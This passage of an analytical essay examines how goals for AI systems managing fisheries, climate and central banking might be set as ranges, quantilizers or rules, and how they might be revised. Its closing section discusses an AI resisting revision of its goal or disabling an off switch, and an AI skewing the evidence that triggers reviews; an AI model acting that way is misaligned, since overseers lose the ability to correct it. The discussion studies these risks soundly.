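- Familiarity: prefer actions close to a default policy, such as the habits of human managers.
- Disordering potential: avoid states from which the AI system could make the future very unpredictable if it malfunctioned.

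When several actions would keep the outcome within the acceptable range, one proposal is that the AI system should make better-rated actions more likely but not maximise any of the criteria used to rate them, since that could bring back the extreme behaviour the range was meant to prevent. Even a purely random choice among these actions gives some safety, because a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

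The proof covers finite systems that never return to an earlier state, which a modeller can arrange by including the date in the state. The experiments used small random decision trees rather than models of fisheries or economies. The guarantee also holds only in the model, so a feedback effect missing from the model can push the real totals outside the range.

### Limits on averages, probabilities and every outcome

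A coin toss between a harvest of 0 and a harvest of 10 meets the goal of an expected harvest of 5. A goal can exclude the coin toss by limiting something other than the average, and the choice of limit decides which policies qualify:

| Yearly catch | Average of at least 4.5 | At least 4 with 95% probability | At least 4 every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| 5 with 99% probability, otherwise 0 | Meets | Meets | Fails |
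| 0 or 10 by coin toss | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Always 4 | Fails | Meets | Meets |

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows with a small example how loose a limit on the average can be. An agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage may average at most 5 units per episode, the best policy goes left with a probability of 5/6 each time. About 17 per cent of episodes then end with no damage and 13 per cent with more than 10 units. If damage may never exceed 5 units in any episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times. The stricter limit doesn't reduce the average reward in this example, since it is 5 under both policies.

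A limit on probability needs a stated period. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a limit that requires the system to stay in a safe set for the whole period with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. A 1 per cent risk of failure each year adds up to 39 per cent over fifty years if the years are independent. Such a limit also ignores the size of a failure, so a catch just below the acceptable range counts the same as a sea with no fish left.

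According to the same paper, a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on probability, but the two are not equivalent. If each year outside the safe set costs 1 and the expected total cost is at most 0.05, the probability of ever leaving the set is at most 5 per cent. A policy that leaves with a probability of 2 per cent but then stays out for fifty years also meets that 5 per cent limit, yet its expected cost is 1.

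*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version of the strictest kind of constraint, which requires the total cost to stay below a threshold with probability 1. In a fishery exposed to storms and disease, probably no policy can guarantee this for the stock. Dima and colleagues' algorithm can handle limits on probability if the user makes an event, such as a total catch outside 9 to 11, one of the metrics. Such a limit would rule out the two-season plan above.

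### States that are already lost

A system can be within all its limits now and still be certain to break one later, whatever policy is followed. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) takes the concept from viability theory, a branch of control theory.

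Suppose that a fish stock $x$ grows by $0.5x(1-x)$ a year, that the crews need a catch of at least 0.1, and that the stock must stay above 0.15. The stock can supply 0.1 a year without shrinking only if

$$0.5x(1-x) \ge 0.1$$

which holds between 0.28 and 0.72. A larger stock shrinks only until it reaches that range, so the kernel contains every stock above about 0.28. A stock of 0.2 breaks neither limit, but it grows by only 0.08 a year. With the smallest permitted catch it falls to 0.18, then 0.15 (just above the limit) and then 0.12. By the sixth year there are too few fish left to supply the catch.

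Kittel and colleagues compute kernels with the Saint-Pierre algorithm, which divides the possible states into a grid and repeatedly deletes those from which every action leads out of the remaining set. In the fishery, the first pass deletes stocks below 0.177, from which every action breaks a limit the next year. The second pass raises this boundary to 0.198 and the third to 0.214, and further passes move it towards 0.276. On a coarse grid, the result generally includes some states from which the system can't be kept within its limits, which is dangerous because they are treated as safe. The algorithm also becomes impractical with many variables, since a grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and 100 trillion for seven.

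The kernel depends on what the goal demands:

| Required yearly catch | Smallest stock that can supply it indefinitely |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 |
| More than 0.125 | None |

Whether the fishery survives also depends on which limits the manager may break. A manager that must take the minimum catch of 0.1 every year loses the fishery. If it may instead close the fishery for one year when the stock is at 0.2, the stock grows to 0.28, just enough to supply 0.1 a year from then on. A goal with several limits should therefore state which one the manager may break first.

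Researchers have calculated viability kernels for real fish species. De Lara, Gajardo and Ramírez (2009), in *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models*, estimated them for Chilean sea bass and alfonsino under requirements for both catch and stock. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, derived an explicit description of the kernel for a type of ecosystem model and illustrated it with Peruvian hake and anchovy. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) deals with a lake and the farmers who pollute it. Outside the kernel for that system, even the strictest control leads to either a lake overloaded with nutrients or farming that can't continue.

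*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) proposes a similar safeguard that blocks an AI system from taking any action that might lead to a state where even the best policy is unsatisfactory. Like the kernel, this safeguard requires a model, and its boundary is uncertain if the threshold is uncertain.

### Planetary boundaries as a goal

Planetary boundaries are limits on human pressure on the Earth, such as a limit on atmospheric carbon, and social foundations are minimum living standards. Together they define an acceptable range for the whole world. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) trained agents to keep two simulated worlds within such a range.

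The smaller model, AYS, comes from Kittel and colleagues. It has three variables: the carbon $A$ added to the atmosphere since pre-industrial times, the world's yearly economic output $Y$, and the knowledge $S$ gained from producing renewable energy. They change as follows:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = E - \frac{A}{50}, \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = (\beta - \theta A)\,Y, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = R - \frac{S}{50}$$

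$E$ is emissions, $R$ is renewable energy production, $\beta$ is a basic growth rate of 3 per cent, and $\theta$ measures how much carbon damages the economy. More knowledge makes renewable energy cheaper, which increases its share. Carbon must stay below 345 billion tonnes and output above $40 trillion. The simulated world starts with 240 billion tonnes of carbon and $70 trillion of output, close to an estimate of the real world. Without intervention, it ends up running entirely on fossil fuels, with 350 billion tonnes and $48 trillion. Each year the agent can halve the basic growth rate, make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, do both, or do neither.

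The larger model, copan:GLOBAL, has seven variables, including population, capital and three stores of carbon. Its social foundation is a yearly consumption of $7,850 per person. The agent can tax carbon, subsidise renewables and protect nature, and each run lasts up to 500 years.

Strnad and colleagues used two rewards. The survival reward is 1 for every step within the limits and 0 otherwise, so it treats all acceptable states alike. The boundary-distance reward rises with distance from the limits, so it turns the acceptable range into a quantity to maximize.

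After enough training in the AYS model, agents with the distance reward always reached a world with no excess carbon and unlimited growth. Some agents with the survival reward also reached it, but others settled close to the limits in what Kittel and colleagues call a backwater, where the world stays acceptable only as long as somebody keeps intervening. From a backwater, no policy can reach a shelter, where the world stays within its limits without any management. The survival reward does not favor shelters over backwaters.

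Successful agents first slowed growth while promoting renewables, then mainly promoted renewables. If the world had too little knowledge of renewables when they switched, it ended in the backwater. Strnad and colleagues report that their agent found routes that were impossible according to the earlier viability calculation. One possible reason is that the grid method tends to miss some routes when calculating which states can reach a target.

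In copan:GLOBAL, partly trained agents often did nothing between years 20 and 60. The world stayed within its limits during that time, much as a fish stock of 0.2 looks acceptable for two years, but it broke the carbon limit after year 100. The agents learned to act early only after many more runs. With still more training, their success declined again, possibly because their stored experience no longer contained enough of the crucial early years. Noisy observations also sharply reduced success, and real measurements are always noisy.

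Both models assume that a single decision-maker acts for the whole world and that nobody evades the carbon tax. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to meet a goal set as a range when the model contains all the feedback, but they don't show that it could cope with people who adapt in unexpected ways.

### Later experiments

In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tried four learning algorithms and three rewards on the AYS model. Success again depended on strong early action. From some starting points the agents seemed certain to fail whatever the reward, because the economy outgrew the supply of renewable energy and burned fossil fuels instead. Wolf and colleagues suspect even the best policy would fail there, which would put those starting points outside the viability kernel.

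*Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) divides the world among several agents that share one atmosphere. When all had the distance reward, groups of six or eight reached the sustainable state in 90 to 94 per cent of runs after long training. When one of two agents was rewarded for output alone, runs succeeded much less often, and when one was rewarded for carbon, none did. Even a shared reward wasn't enough if climate damage barely affected one agent's economy, because that agent pursued output.

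The distance reward also had a loophole. Reaching the sustainable state ended the run, so an agent facing a carbon-maximising opponent could collect more reward by slowing the damage without ever reaching that state. Discounting future rewards closed the loophole.

Vrizzi and O'Neill (2025), in *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning*, used the "Doughnut", the economist Kate Raworth's picture of the space between social and planetary limits. In their toy economy, about 9 per cent of the possible combinations of consumption and efficiency lay within this space, and a simple learning agent reached it. Their score still rises inside the range because it is a weighted sum of the margins by which the economy meets each limit. With equal weights, margins of 0.01 and 0.30 score 0.155, while two margins of 0.10 score 0.10. An economy that barely meets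 one limit can therefore score higher than one that safely meets both. Vrizzi and O'Neill concede that such a sum isn't fully consistent with the Doughnut, in which doing well on one measure shouldn't compensate for doing worse on another.

### Objections to ranges

Someone has to choose the range, and small changes to it can decide what counts as success. In the AYS model, the unmanaged fossil-fuel world exceeds the carbon limit by less than 2 per cent. With Kittel and colleagues' parameters, that world would fall within the limit of 600 billion tonnes that Wolf and colleagues used. Kittel and colleagues chose the world's output in 2000 as the social foundation and wrote that the "exact value is open for discussion". Strnad and colleagues argue that limits like these can still be easier to justify and understand than a social welfare function with a disputed discount rate. That seems right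 for limits most people agree on, but a range doesn't settle a dispute over how much carbon or poverty is acceptable.

Any remaining incentive can also push a policy to the edge of the range. An incentive to save money, for example, pushes an AI system towards the cheapest acceptable outcome, which is often the riskiest. A fish stock of 0.28 is just inside the kernel, so a bad year that kills another 0.01 puts it outside. A safety margin helps, as does choosing at random among acceptable outcomes if the range lies well inside the kernel.

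A range can also forgo large benefits if value falls quickly as outcomes move away from the best one. On the farm, with a true value of $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, any output between 3 and 7 achieves at least 97 per cent of the best value if the farm uses its whole budget, while maximising output loses 29 per cent. If the true value were $x + 0.1y$ instead, the same range would lose at least 27 per cent. Ranges therefore suit goals where having enough of several things matters more than having a lot of one. They are less suited to a search for a cure, because an AI system has no reason to look for a better drug once it has found an adequate one.

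### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits optimisation without setting an acceptable range for the goal. Dima and colleagues describe it as an agent that ranks the actions in a "base distribution" by expected return and picks at random from the top few per cent. In a fishery, the base distribution could be the catch limits that human managers tend to choose.

The method limits how much more likely a rare disaster can become. Suppose one in 10,000 of the managers' choices would destroy the stock through an effect missing from the model, and the model mistakenly scores these choices highest. A maximiser would always pick one of them. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent has at most a one in 1,000 chance of picking one, because discarding nine-tenths of the choices makes the remaining ones at most ten times as likely. This protection works even if nobody knows about the effect, as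 long as managers rarely choose such actions.

Repeated decisions weaken the protection, because a risk of one in 1,000 per yearly decision grows to about 5 per cent over fifty years. A series of actions can also be unfamiliar even if each action is familiar. Human managers may set a very high catch limit in one year out of ten and lower ones in the rest. If high limits score best in the model, the quantilizer sets one every year, and nobody has seen how the fish or the skippers respond to that.

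## Steering by rules instead of outcome targets

An acceptable range or a quantilizer limits how hard an AI system pursues an outcome, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are good. Several writers doubt that anyone can specify this adequately for an economy or an ecosystem. If they are right, an AI system might do better to design or maintain rules, such as limits on who may fish where, and let the people who live under those rules determine the results.

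### Knowledge that no planner has

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts a planner needs are scattered among many people and that nobody has them all. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics lose this kind of knowledge because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. A figure for total fish landings doesn't show that the ice machine in one harbour has broken down.

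In "The Use of Knowledge in Society", Friedrich Hayek argued for leaving decisions to the people on the spot, who can learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and existing users economise, without needing to know which of the two happened.

"Competition as a Discovery Procedure", a 1968 lecture published in English as Hayek (2002), goes further by describing competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown. People find out which goods are scarce, and even which things are goods, by trying to sell them. Many skills consist of noticing an opportunity when it appears, and the people who have them couldn't list them for a government office. Even a planner with every existing record would therefore not know the results of attempts that nobody has made. An outcome target also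 imposes a single ranking of aims on a market, which according to the lecture has none, since its members want different and often opposed things.

Hayek's tin example works because somebody owns the tin, whereas fish in the open sea belong to nobody until a boat catches them. When fish become scarce and the price rises, consumers buy less, but every skipper has more reason to go out. Hayek's argument therefore counts against directing each boat centrally, and much less against having rules for the fishery.

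### More disturbances than responses

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a different reason for doubt in the 1950s, the law of requisite variety. Suppose the weather changes a fish stock each year by a whole number of units between −3 and +3, and a manager who sees the change can offset it by adjusting the catch. To end exactly on target every year, the manager needs seven different responses, one for each disturbance. More generally, if the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes, then

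$$\text{number of outcomes} \ge \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

If a system faces seven kinds of disturbance, and each produces a different outcome under any given response, a manager with only one response gets seven outcomes. A manager with three responses gets at least three. An economy faces far more kinds of disturbance than its central bank has interest rates to adjust.

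*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines requisite variety more broadly, as enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. This includes how often the controller can act. A manager who can choose among seven catch limits, but only once a year, can do nothing about a disease that breaks out between decisions.

However, a controller only has to offset the disturbances that matter. If any result within one unit of the target is acceptable, three responses are enough: add two units, do nothing, or remove two. Under the law, exact targets require more responses than ranges do, which is another reason to use ranges. The responses also don't all have to come from the controller. If fifty skippers each choose among three responses to local conditions, there are about $7 \times 10^{23}$ possible combinations, which no central office could match.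 Whether those combinations help depends on what the skippers are trying to achieve, which rules can influence.

### Disputed aims and missing models

In *Position*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) uses Rittel and Webber's 1973 distinction between tame and wicked problems. A tame problem has a stable aim and an agreed test of success. Turning the turbines of a wind farm to produce the most electricity is an example. In a wicked problem, people dispute the aim, the aim changes over time, and every intervention changes the problem. Pérez-Ortiz considers climate change, conservation and poverty wicked problems and thinks standard AI methods are poorly suited to them.

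Self-driving cars, one of the paper's examples, cut operating emissions by 21 per cent on average by driving more efficiently, but they also make travel easier, which could lead households to drive between 2 and 47 per cent more. An increase of about 27 per cent would cancel the saving, even though the cars would still meet a goal of lower emissions per mile.

This example mainly shows that the goal was too narrow, because "lower total emissions" is just as easy to write. Conservation is harder, since people who live beside a forest and people who want to protect it may disagree about what it is for. Pérez-Ortiz still supports setting goals, but asks designers to state their criteria for success before they build a model and to show trade-offs instead of a single score. Pérez-Ortiz also wants AI research to serve shared agendas such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Governments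 agreed on those, at least in broad terms, so some agreement about aims is possible even for wicked problems.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith criticize the models rather than the goals. They argue that machine learning relies on the future resembling the training data, while complex systems have no stable set of possible states. Good results on past data therefore don't guarantee good results in the future. A bigger neural network doesn't solve this. The theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function assumes a fixed function on a bounded range of inputs, and it doesn't show that training will find the approximation.

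They are writing about human-level AI, not economic policy, and they concede that partial models of complex systems work for limited purposes. A partial model may be enough to manage a fishery. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that a model will fail. If it were reason enough to rule out outcome targets, it would also rule out human managers, who learn from the past too, and it would count against rules, because anyone who chooses a rule expects it to have certain effects.

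*Magical systems thinking* (Works in Progress, 2025) describes a method that worked at a small scale but failed at a larger one. The engineer Jay Forrester calmed wild swings in output at a refrigerator factory in Kentucky by studying its whole supply chain, which had four parts under one management. In 1970 he began a model of the world economy, and in most of its scenarios living standards started an irreversible decline by 2025. World output is now about five times its 1970 level. The essay cites the paediatrician John Gall's claim that every complex system that works grew out of a simple one that worked. One old model is weak evidence for such a general law, but it is a good reason to be cautious about extending a method from a factory to the world.

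### What more data and computing change

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it turns local know-how into transferable data and can process more data than any human planner. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive what the neighbours would buy, but Walmart's analysis of its sales data can now give the executive the advantage.

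Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. As long as only the managers can hold the local knowledge, everyone together earns more if the managers also own the shops. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is better whenever

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and $\alpha$ is the share of that value the manager could realise without headquarters. If $\alpha$ is a half, the condition holds when $\lambda$ is greater than 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation may still be better when $\lambda$ is lower.

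Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from the center to local decision-makers. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand as well as a chain's headquarters does. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about whole economies from a model of firms.

Better data processing helps only with knowledge that already exists, and there are no data on fishing gear that nobody has built. An AI system could help discover new knowledge by running its own experiments, but nobody could have written the results into its goal beforehand. The Lucas critique also applies here. Fernandez-Villaverde adds in *Has Machine Learning Rendered Simple Rules Obsolete?* that people need a reason to reveal what they know. For example, if next year's quota depends on what skippers report, they will report whatever raises it.

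This surviving part of Hayek's argument is hard to test. He admits that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts that are unknown beforehand, and he relies on a broad comparison of societies with and without competition. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) points out that innovation has unpredictable consequences, which makes its benefits ambiguous. Sonar, for instance, helped boats find fish cheaply, which also let them deplete fish stocks faster.

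Central banks are a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody can write a usable target. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank both aim for 2 per cent inflation. They missed badly in 2021 and 2022, but few economists concluded that central banks should have no target. The target covers only an average and leaves individual prices to buyers and sellers, so setting it requires little of the knowledge Hayek had in mind. A more moderate version of his claim seems right: the more detail a target prescribes, the more it depends on things the planner doesn't know.

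### Rules that leave people their own aims

*The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974) compares the sensible policymaker to a gardener, who provides good conditions for plants, rather than a craftsman, who shapes every piece. An AI system that followed this approach would set the conditions under which people act and let them decide what to do.

With tradable fishing quotas, a manager can limit the total catch and let skippers trade shares of it, without having to learn any skipper's costs. Suppose the limit is 10 tonnes and each of two skippers gets half. Anna makes a profit of 300 a tonne and Ben 500, so together they make 4,000. If Ben buys Anna's quota at 400 a tonne, both are better off and their total profit rises to 5,000.

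Incentive design can also discourage dishonest reports. Suppose three skippers would pay at most 90, 70 and 40 for a licence, and the highest bidder gets it but pays the second-highest bid. The first skipper gains nothing by bidding less than 90, because a lower bid wouldn't reduce the price of 70 and might lose the licence. Honest bidding is the best strategy for all three, unless they collude.

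Krakauer calls this broader approach emergent engineering. Designers change the rewards that people or organisms face, tolerate many individual errors as long as they average out, and judge the range of outcomes instead of aiming for one. Like vaccines, a brain implant that restores a lost function works largely through adaptation, because the brain learns to use it. Krakauer expects outcomes that are desirable but never optimal, and admits that the programme is very ambitious. His examples are all successes, so it is hard to tell how often the approach fails.

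The people concerned can also make the rules themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described about a hundred fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, who had fought over the best fishing spots. They agreed on a list of spots, far enough apart that one boat's nets would not block another's. Each September they drew lots for starting places, and then every boat moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Enforcement took almost no effort, because a fisher who found someone else in a good spot on his day had a strong reason to object.

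Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that fit local conditions and that users could help change, monitoring, and penalties that start small. She also found failures, such as Bodrum on Turkey's Aegean coast, where small boats, trawlers and charter boats competed and no effective rules emerged. Her successes mostly come from small, settled groups, so they are weaker evidence about managing a national economy. In a fishery like Alanya's, an AI system could publish the rota and check the boats' positions, while the fishers kept the right to change the rules.

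### Why a planner can gain from being bound

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a planner with the right goal and the right model can still do worse by choosing the best action in each period than by following a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government doesn't want houses. If people believed the government would never build dams there, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses stand, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there anyway and the government ends up building the dams.

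The earlier inflation example shows the same problem in numbers. Unemployment is $u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$, where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is what people expect. Suppose the central bank would like inflation of 2 per cent and unemployment of 3 per cent, and minimises

$$(\pi - 2)^2 + (u - 3)^2$$

If it takes expectations as given each year, its best choice is $\pi = 2.8 + 0.2(\pi^e - 2)$. Let people expect whatever inflation was last year:

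| Year | Inflation expected | Inflation chosen | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 4.60 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.96 | 4.92 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 4.98 | 4.92 |
| Eventually | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Every year under a 2 per cent rule | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

The unbound bank does better than the bound one in the first year, but by the end of the third its total loss is larger, and after that it has higher inflation without lower unemployment. Kydland and Prescott assumed that people foresee the bank's choice, which removes even the first year's gain. In the terms used earlier for taxes, 3 per cent is the performatively stable policy and 2 per cent is the optimal one.

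Commitment has a price when something unexpected happens. Suppose a shock raises or lowers unemployment by $s$ points, with equal probability, after people have formed their expectations. With expectations correct on average, the average losses are:

| Policy | Average loss | Shocks of 1 point | Shocks of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation always 2 per cent | $4 + s^2$ | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| Best choice each year | $5 + 0.8s^2$ | 5.8 | 12.2 |
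| Rule that sets inflation at $2 + 0.4s$ | $4 + 0.8s^2$ | 4.8 | 11.2 |

The rigid rule performs worse than free choice once shocks exceed about 2.2 points. A rule with a built-in response performs better than both, but only for shocks that its designers included.

An AI system seems a good candidate for commitment because software can keep following a rule even when breaking it would bring a short-term gain. But the commitment has to bind whoever can retrain the system. If an operator retrains it every year to minimise the latest loss, taking expectations as given, the system will behave like the unbound bank in the first table.

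### Rules need a standard too

Somebody still has to decide which rules are good. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek says that rules should give "any randomly selected individual" the best possible prospects of pursuing his aims. This standard is less neutral than it sounds because it leaves open what counts as the best prospects.

Whether a rule is good can depend on whether it is judged by the average outcome or by the typical person's outcome, as in a gamble that Landgrebe and Smith take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a person's wealth grows by half or shrinks by 40 per cent, with equal probability, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with 100 and gambles separately, the average after 20 rounds is 265, but the median is 35, and only about a quarter of people have more than they started with. If a large group pooled its wealth and shared it equally after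 each round, nearly everyone would get close to the 5 per cent, although real people who share their losses might become careless.

An AI system that designs rules therefore needs a goal as much as one that sets catch limits. The tax planner described earlier designs rules, since it sets tax rates and lets workers decide what to do. Its schedules depended on the welfare formula the researchers chose. Rules may also leave out something essential. Alanya's rota determines who fishes where but doesn't limit the total catch, so the stock could shrink even if the rota were perfectly fair.

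Judging rules instead of single decisions reduces what the designer has to know. To judge a quota market, an AI system can look at the size of the fish stock, the spread of incomes and the number of disputes, without knowing why Ben's costs are lower than Anna's. But rules take longer to judge, because people need years to learn how to use them and how to get round them. A market may raise total profit within two years and still have moved every quota to one port by the tenth. Whether that is a failure depends on the standard used. If nobody wrote the standard down before trading began, the people who gained from the trading will have a stake in which one is chosen.

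## Revising the goal over time

A standard written before a policy starts also preserves what its writers believed at the time, and a goal for a fishery or an economy may have to last for decades.

People learn more about a system while an AI manages it. The sample fishery goal given earlier forbids letting the stock fall below 30,000 tonnes. If biologists later find that the stock can't recover once it falls below 50,000 tonnes, that limit is too low to prevent a collapse.

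Conditions also change. According to the Bank of Canada's *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework*, inflation stayed near 2 per cent for 25 years before the COVID-19 pandemic, and supply disruptions mostly had small or brief effects on it. The pandemic then tested the bank's goal as nothing had before. The bank's 2026 speech *Canada’s monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs* adds that some changes are permanent and alter how much an economy can produce without causing inflation.

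People's values also change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago may no longer be acceptable.

### How Canada revises its inflation target

Central banks have more practice than most institutions at revising a written goal. The Bank of Canada sets interest rates independently, but its inflation target comes from an agreement with the federal government, which the two review every five years. Lord (2026), in *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*, reports that the agreement of 5 November 2026 keeps the target at 2 per cent, the midpoint of a 1 to 3 per cent range. The new agreement runs from January 2027 to December 2031, according to the Bank's *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework*. Researchers at the Bank had spent several years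 studying how to respond to supply shocks, how to measure underlying inflation, and how housing and interest rates affect each other.

More than a year before the renewal, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that the Bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, had ruled out changing the target itself: "Now is not the time to question the target." According to Global News' *Global economic shocks ‘likely to be larger, more frequent,’ BoC’s Macklem says*, he later explained that the target was worth keeping because Canadians had seen the Bank meet it for 25 years, so they expected inflation to come back down even when it rose sharply. This again supports commitment, but reviewers can't discover that 2 per cent is the wrong number if they aren't allowed to question it.

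The Bank of Canada also changed how it pursues its 2 per cent inflation target. Libnanews' *Canada* reports that the Bank will still wait out supply shocks that fade quickly, but may respond sooner to those that could last. HeadTopics' *Bank of Canada Adjusts Inflation Metrics to Support 2 Per Cent Target* reports that the Bank's main measure of underlying inflation will again be CPIX, which leaves out eight fixed groups of items, including petrol and mortgage interest.

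The wording on employment also seems to have changed. Under the previous agreement, which MNI published, the Bank would use the 1 to 3 per cent range to seek the highest sustainable employment when conditions allowed. The Bank also promised to build models of how climate change affects the economy, according to the joint statement on its website (Bank of Canada, 2021). HeadTopics, a weak source, reports that the new agreement contains neither passage. The change may make little practical difference, because Lord reports that the Bank keeps the flexibility to support growth and a healthy labour market.

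Deleting a sentence from a goal could make a large difference to an AI system. Officials who have weighed employment for years can keep doing so after the sentence about it is deleted. But in the reward that Wang and colleagues gave their simulated central bank, unemployment had a weight of 0.5, and deleting that term would set the weight to zero.

### Correcting a goal with old information

The previous Canadian agreement dates from December 2021. Inflation peaked at 8.1 per cent in 2022, so the first agreement that could reflect that experience starts more than four years after the peak. In the meantime, the Bank could still raise interest rates. An AI system can likewise change its actions between reviews, but if its goal is wrong, it will choose those actions by the wrong standard.

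Delay also limits how boldly reviewers can correct a goal. Let $e_t$ be the error in one of the goal's weights at review $t$. Each review corrects a share $k$ of the measured error, but the measurement describes the situation $d$ reviews ago:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-d}$$

If an error of 10 suddenly appears, this happens:

| Reviews since the error appeared | No delay, $k = 0.8$ | One-review delay, $k = 0.8$ | Two-review delay, $k = 0.8$ | Two-review delay, $k = 0.3$ |
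|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −6.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −15.6 | −1.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
| 10 | 0.0 | −3.8 | 21.5 | −1.6 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 10.9 | −0.1 |

A correction of 0.8 works with a delay of one review, although the error swings back and forth before it dies out. With a delay of two, the swings grow. By the third review the error is down to 2, but the next two corrections still respond to measurements of 10, and they push it to −14. The error dies out only if

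$$k < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}$$

which gives a limit of 1 for a delay of one review, 0.62 for two and 0.45 for three.

More frequent reviews help less than one might expect. If a goal's effects take ten years to show, reviews every five years have a delay of two reviews, and each can correct up to 62 per cent of the measured error. With yearly reviews, the delay is ten reviews and the limit falls to 15 per cent. Five yearly corrections add up to 75 per cent, so the goal can change hardly any faster than it could with one review every five years.

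Reviewers can avoid overcorrecting by keeping track of corrections whose effects have not appeared yet and waiting for those effects before making more. But this requires knowing roughly what each correction will do, and reviewers may not know that when the system adapts to its goal.

### Reviews by date and reviews by evidence

A goal could come up for review whenever the evidence against it becomes strong enough, instead of on a fixed date. If reviews happen every five years and an important discovery is equally likely at any time, the average delay between the discovery and the next review is two and a half years. A trigger based on evidence could start the review at once.

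Triggers also go off by accident. Suppose managers track five independent indicators and hold a review whenever one of them ends the year more than two standard deviations from its forecast. Even if the forecasts are sound and the errors normally distributed, they will hold a review in 21 per cent of years, about as often as Canada's scheduled reviews. With a trigger at three standard deviations, false alarms come only about once in 74 years, but a real fault has to become large before it prompts a review.

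A trigger also responds only to what someone has decided to measure. During the Canadian consultation, many people complained that the official price index didn't match what they paid in shops, and CityNews' *Public support is strong for two per cent inflation target* (2026) reports that this reduced their trust in the Bank. No trigger based on that index could have detected the problem. Officials learned of it by asking people in person as part of a scheduled review.

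Triggers can also reopen a goal at a bad time. A trigger based on inflation would have reopened Canada's target in 2022, when a higher target would have been most tempting. If people had expected this, they would have had less reason to believe that the Bank of Canada would bring inflation back to 2 per cent. Scheduled reviews therefore seem better for changing the goal, while triggers are better for bringing a review forward or restricting an AI system's actions until the reviewers meet. The evidence for a trigger shouldn't come only from the AI system, because a system that produces both the forecasts and the measurements can affect whether a review happens.

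### Why an AI system may resist a new goal

An AI system with a fixed goal uses that goal to evaluate any proposed replacement. Suppose an AI system manages the fishery in the earlier discounting example at a discount rate of 10 per cent, and the public then decides that future catches should count in full. The stock would have to grow from 0.40 to 0.50, and under the old goal, the catch given up to allow this growth outweighs the later gains by 0.05, about five months' catch. Preventing the revision therefore improves the AI system's score if doing so loses less than 0.05. This reasoning doesn't assume that the AI system wants to survive.

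The incentive matters only if the AI system can detect it and act on it. A program that outputs one catch limit a year and was trained in a simulator without reviews has never been rewarded for avoiding a review. The concern is more serious for an AI system that plans ahead, knows when the review is, and writes the report for it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses the simplest version of the conflict, in which a human can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable the switch. The paper proposes solving this by making the robot uncertain about its goal. The robot tries to achieve whatever the human values, doesn't know exactly what that is, and treats a press of the switch as evidence that it was about to do something bad.

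Consider an action that the robot thinks is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
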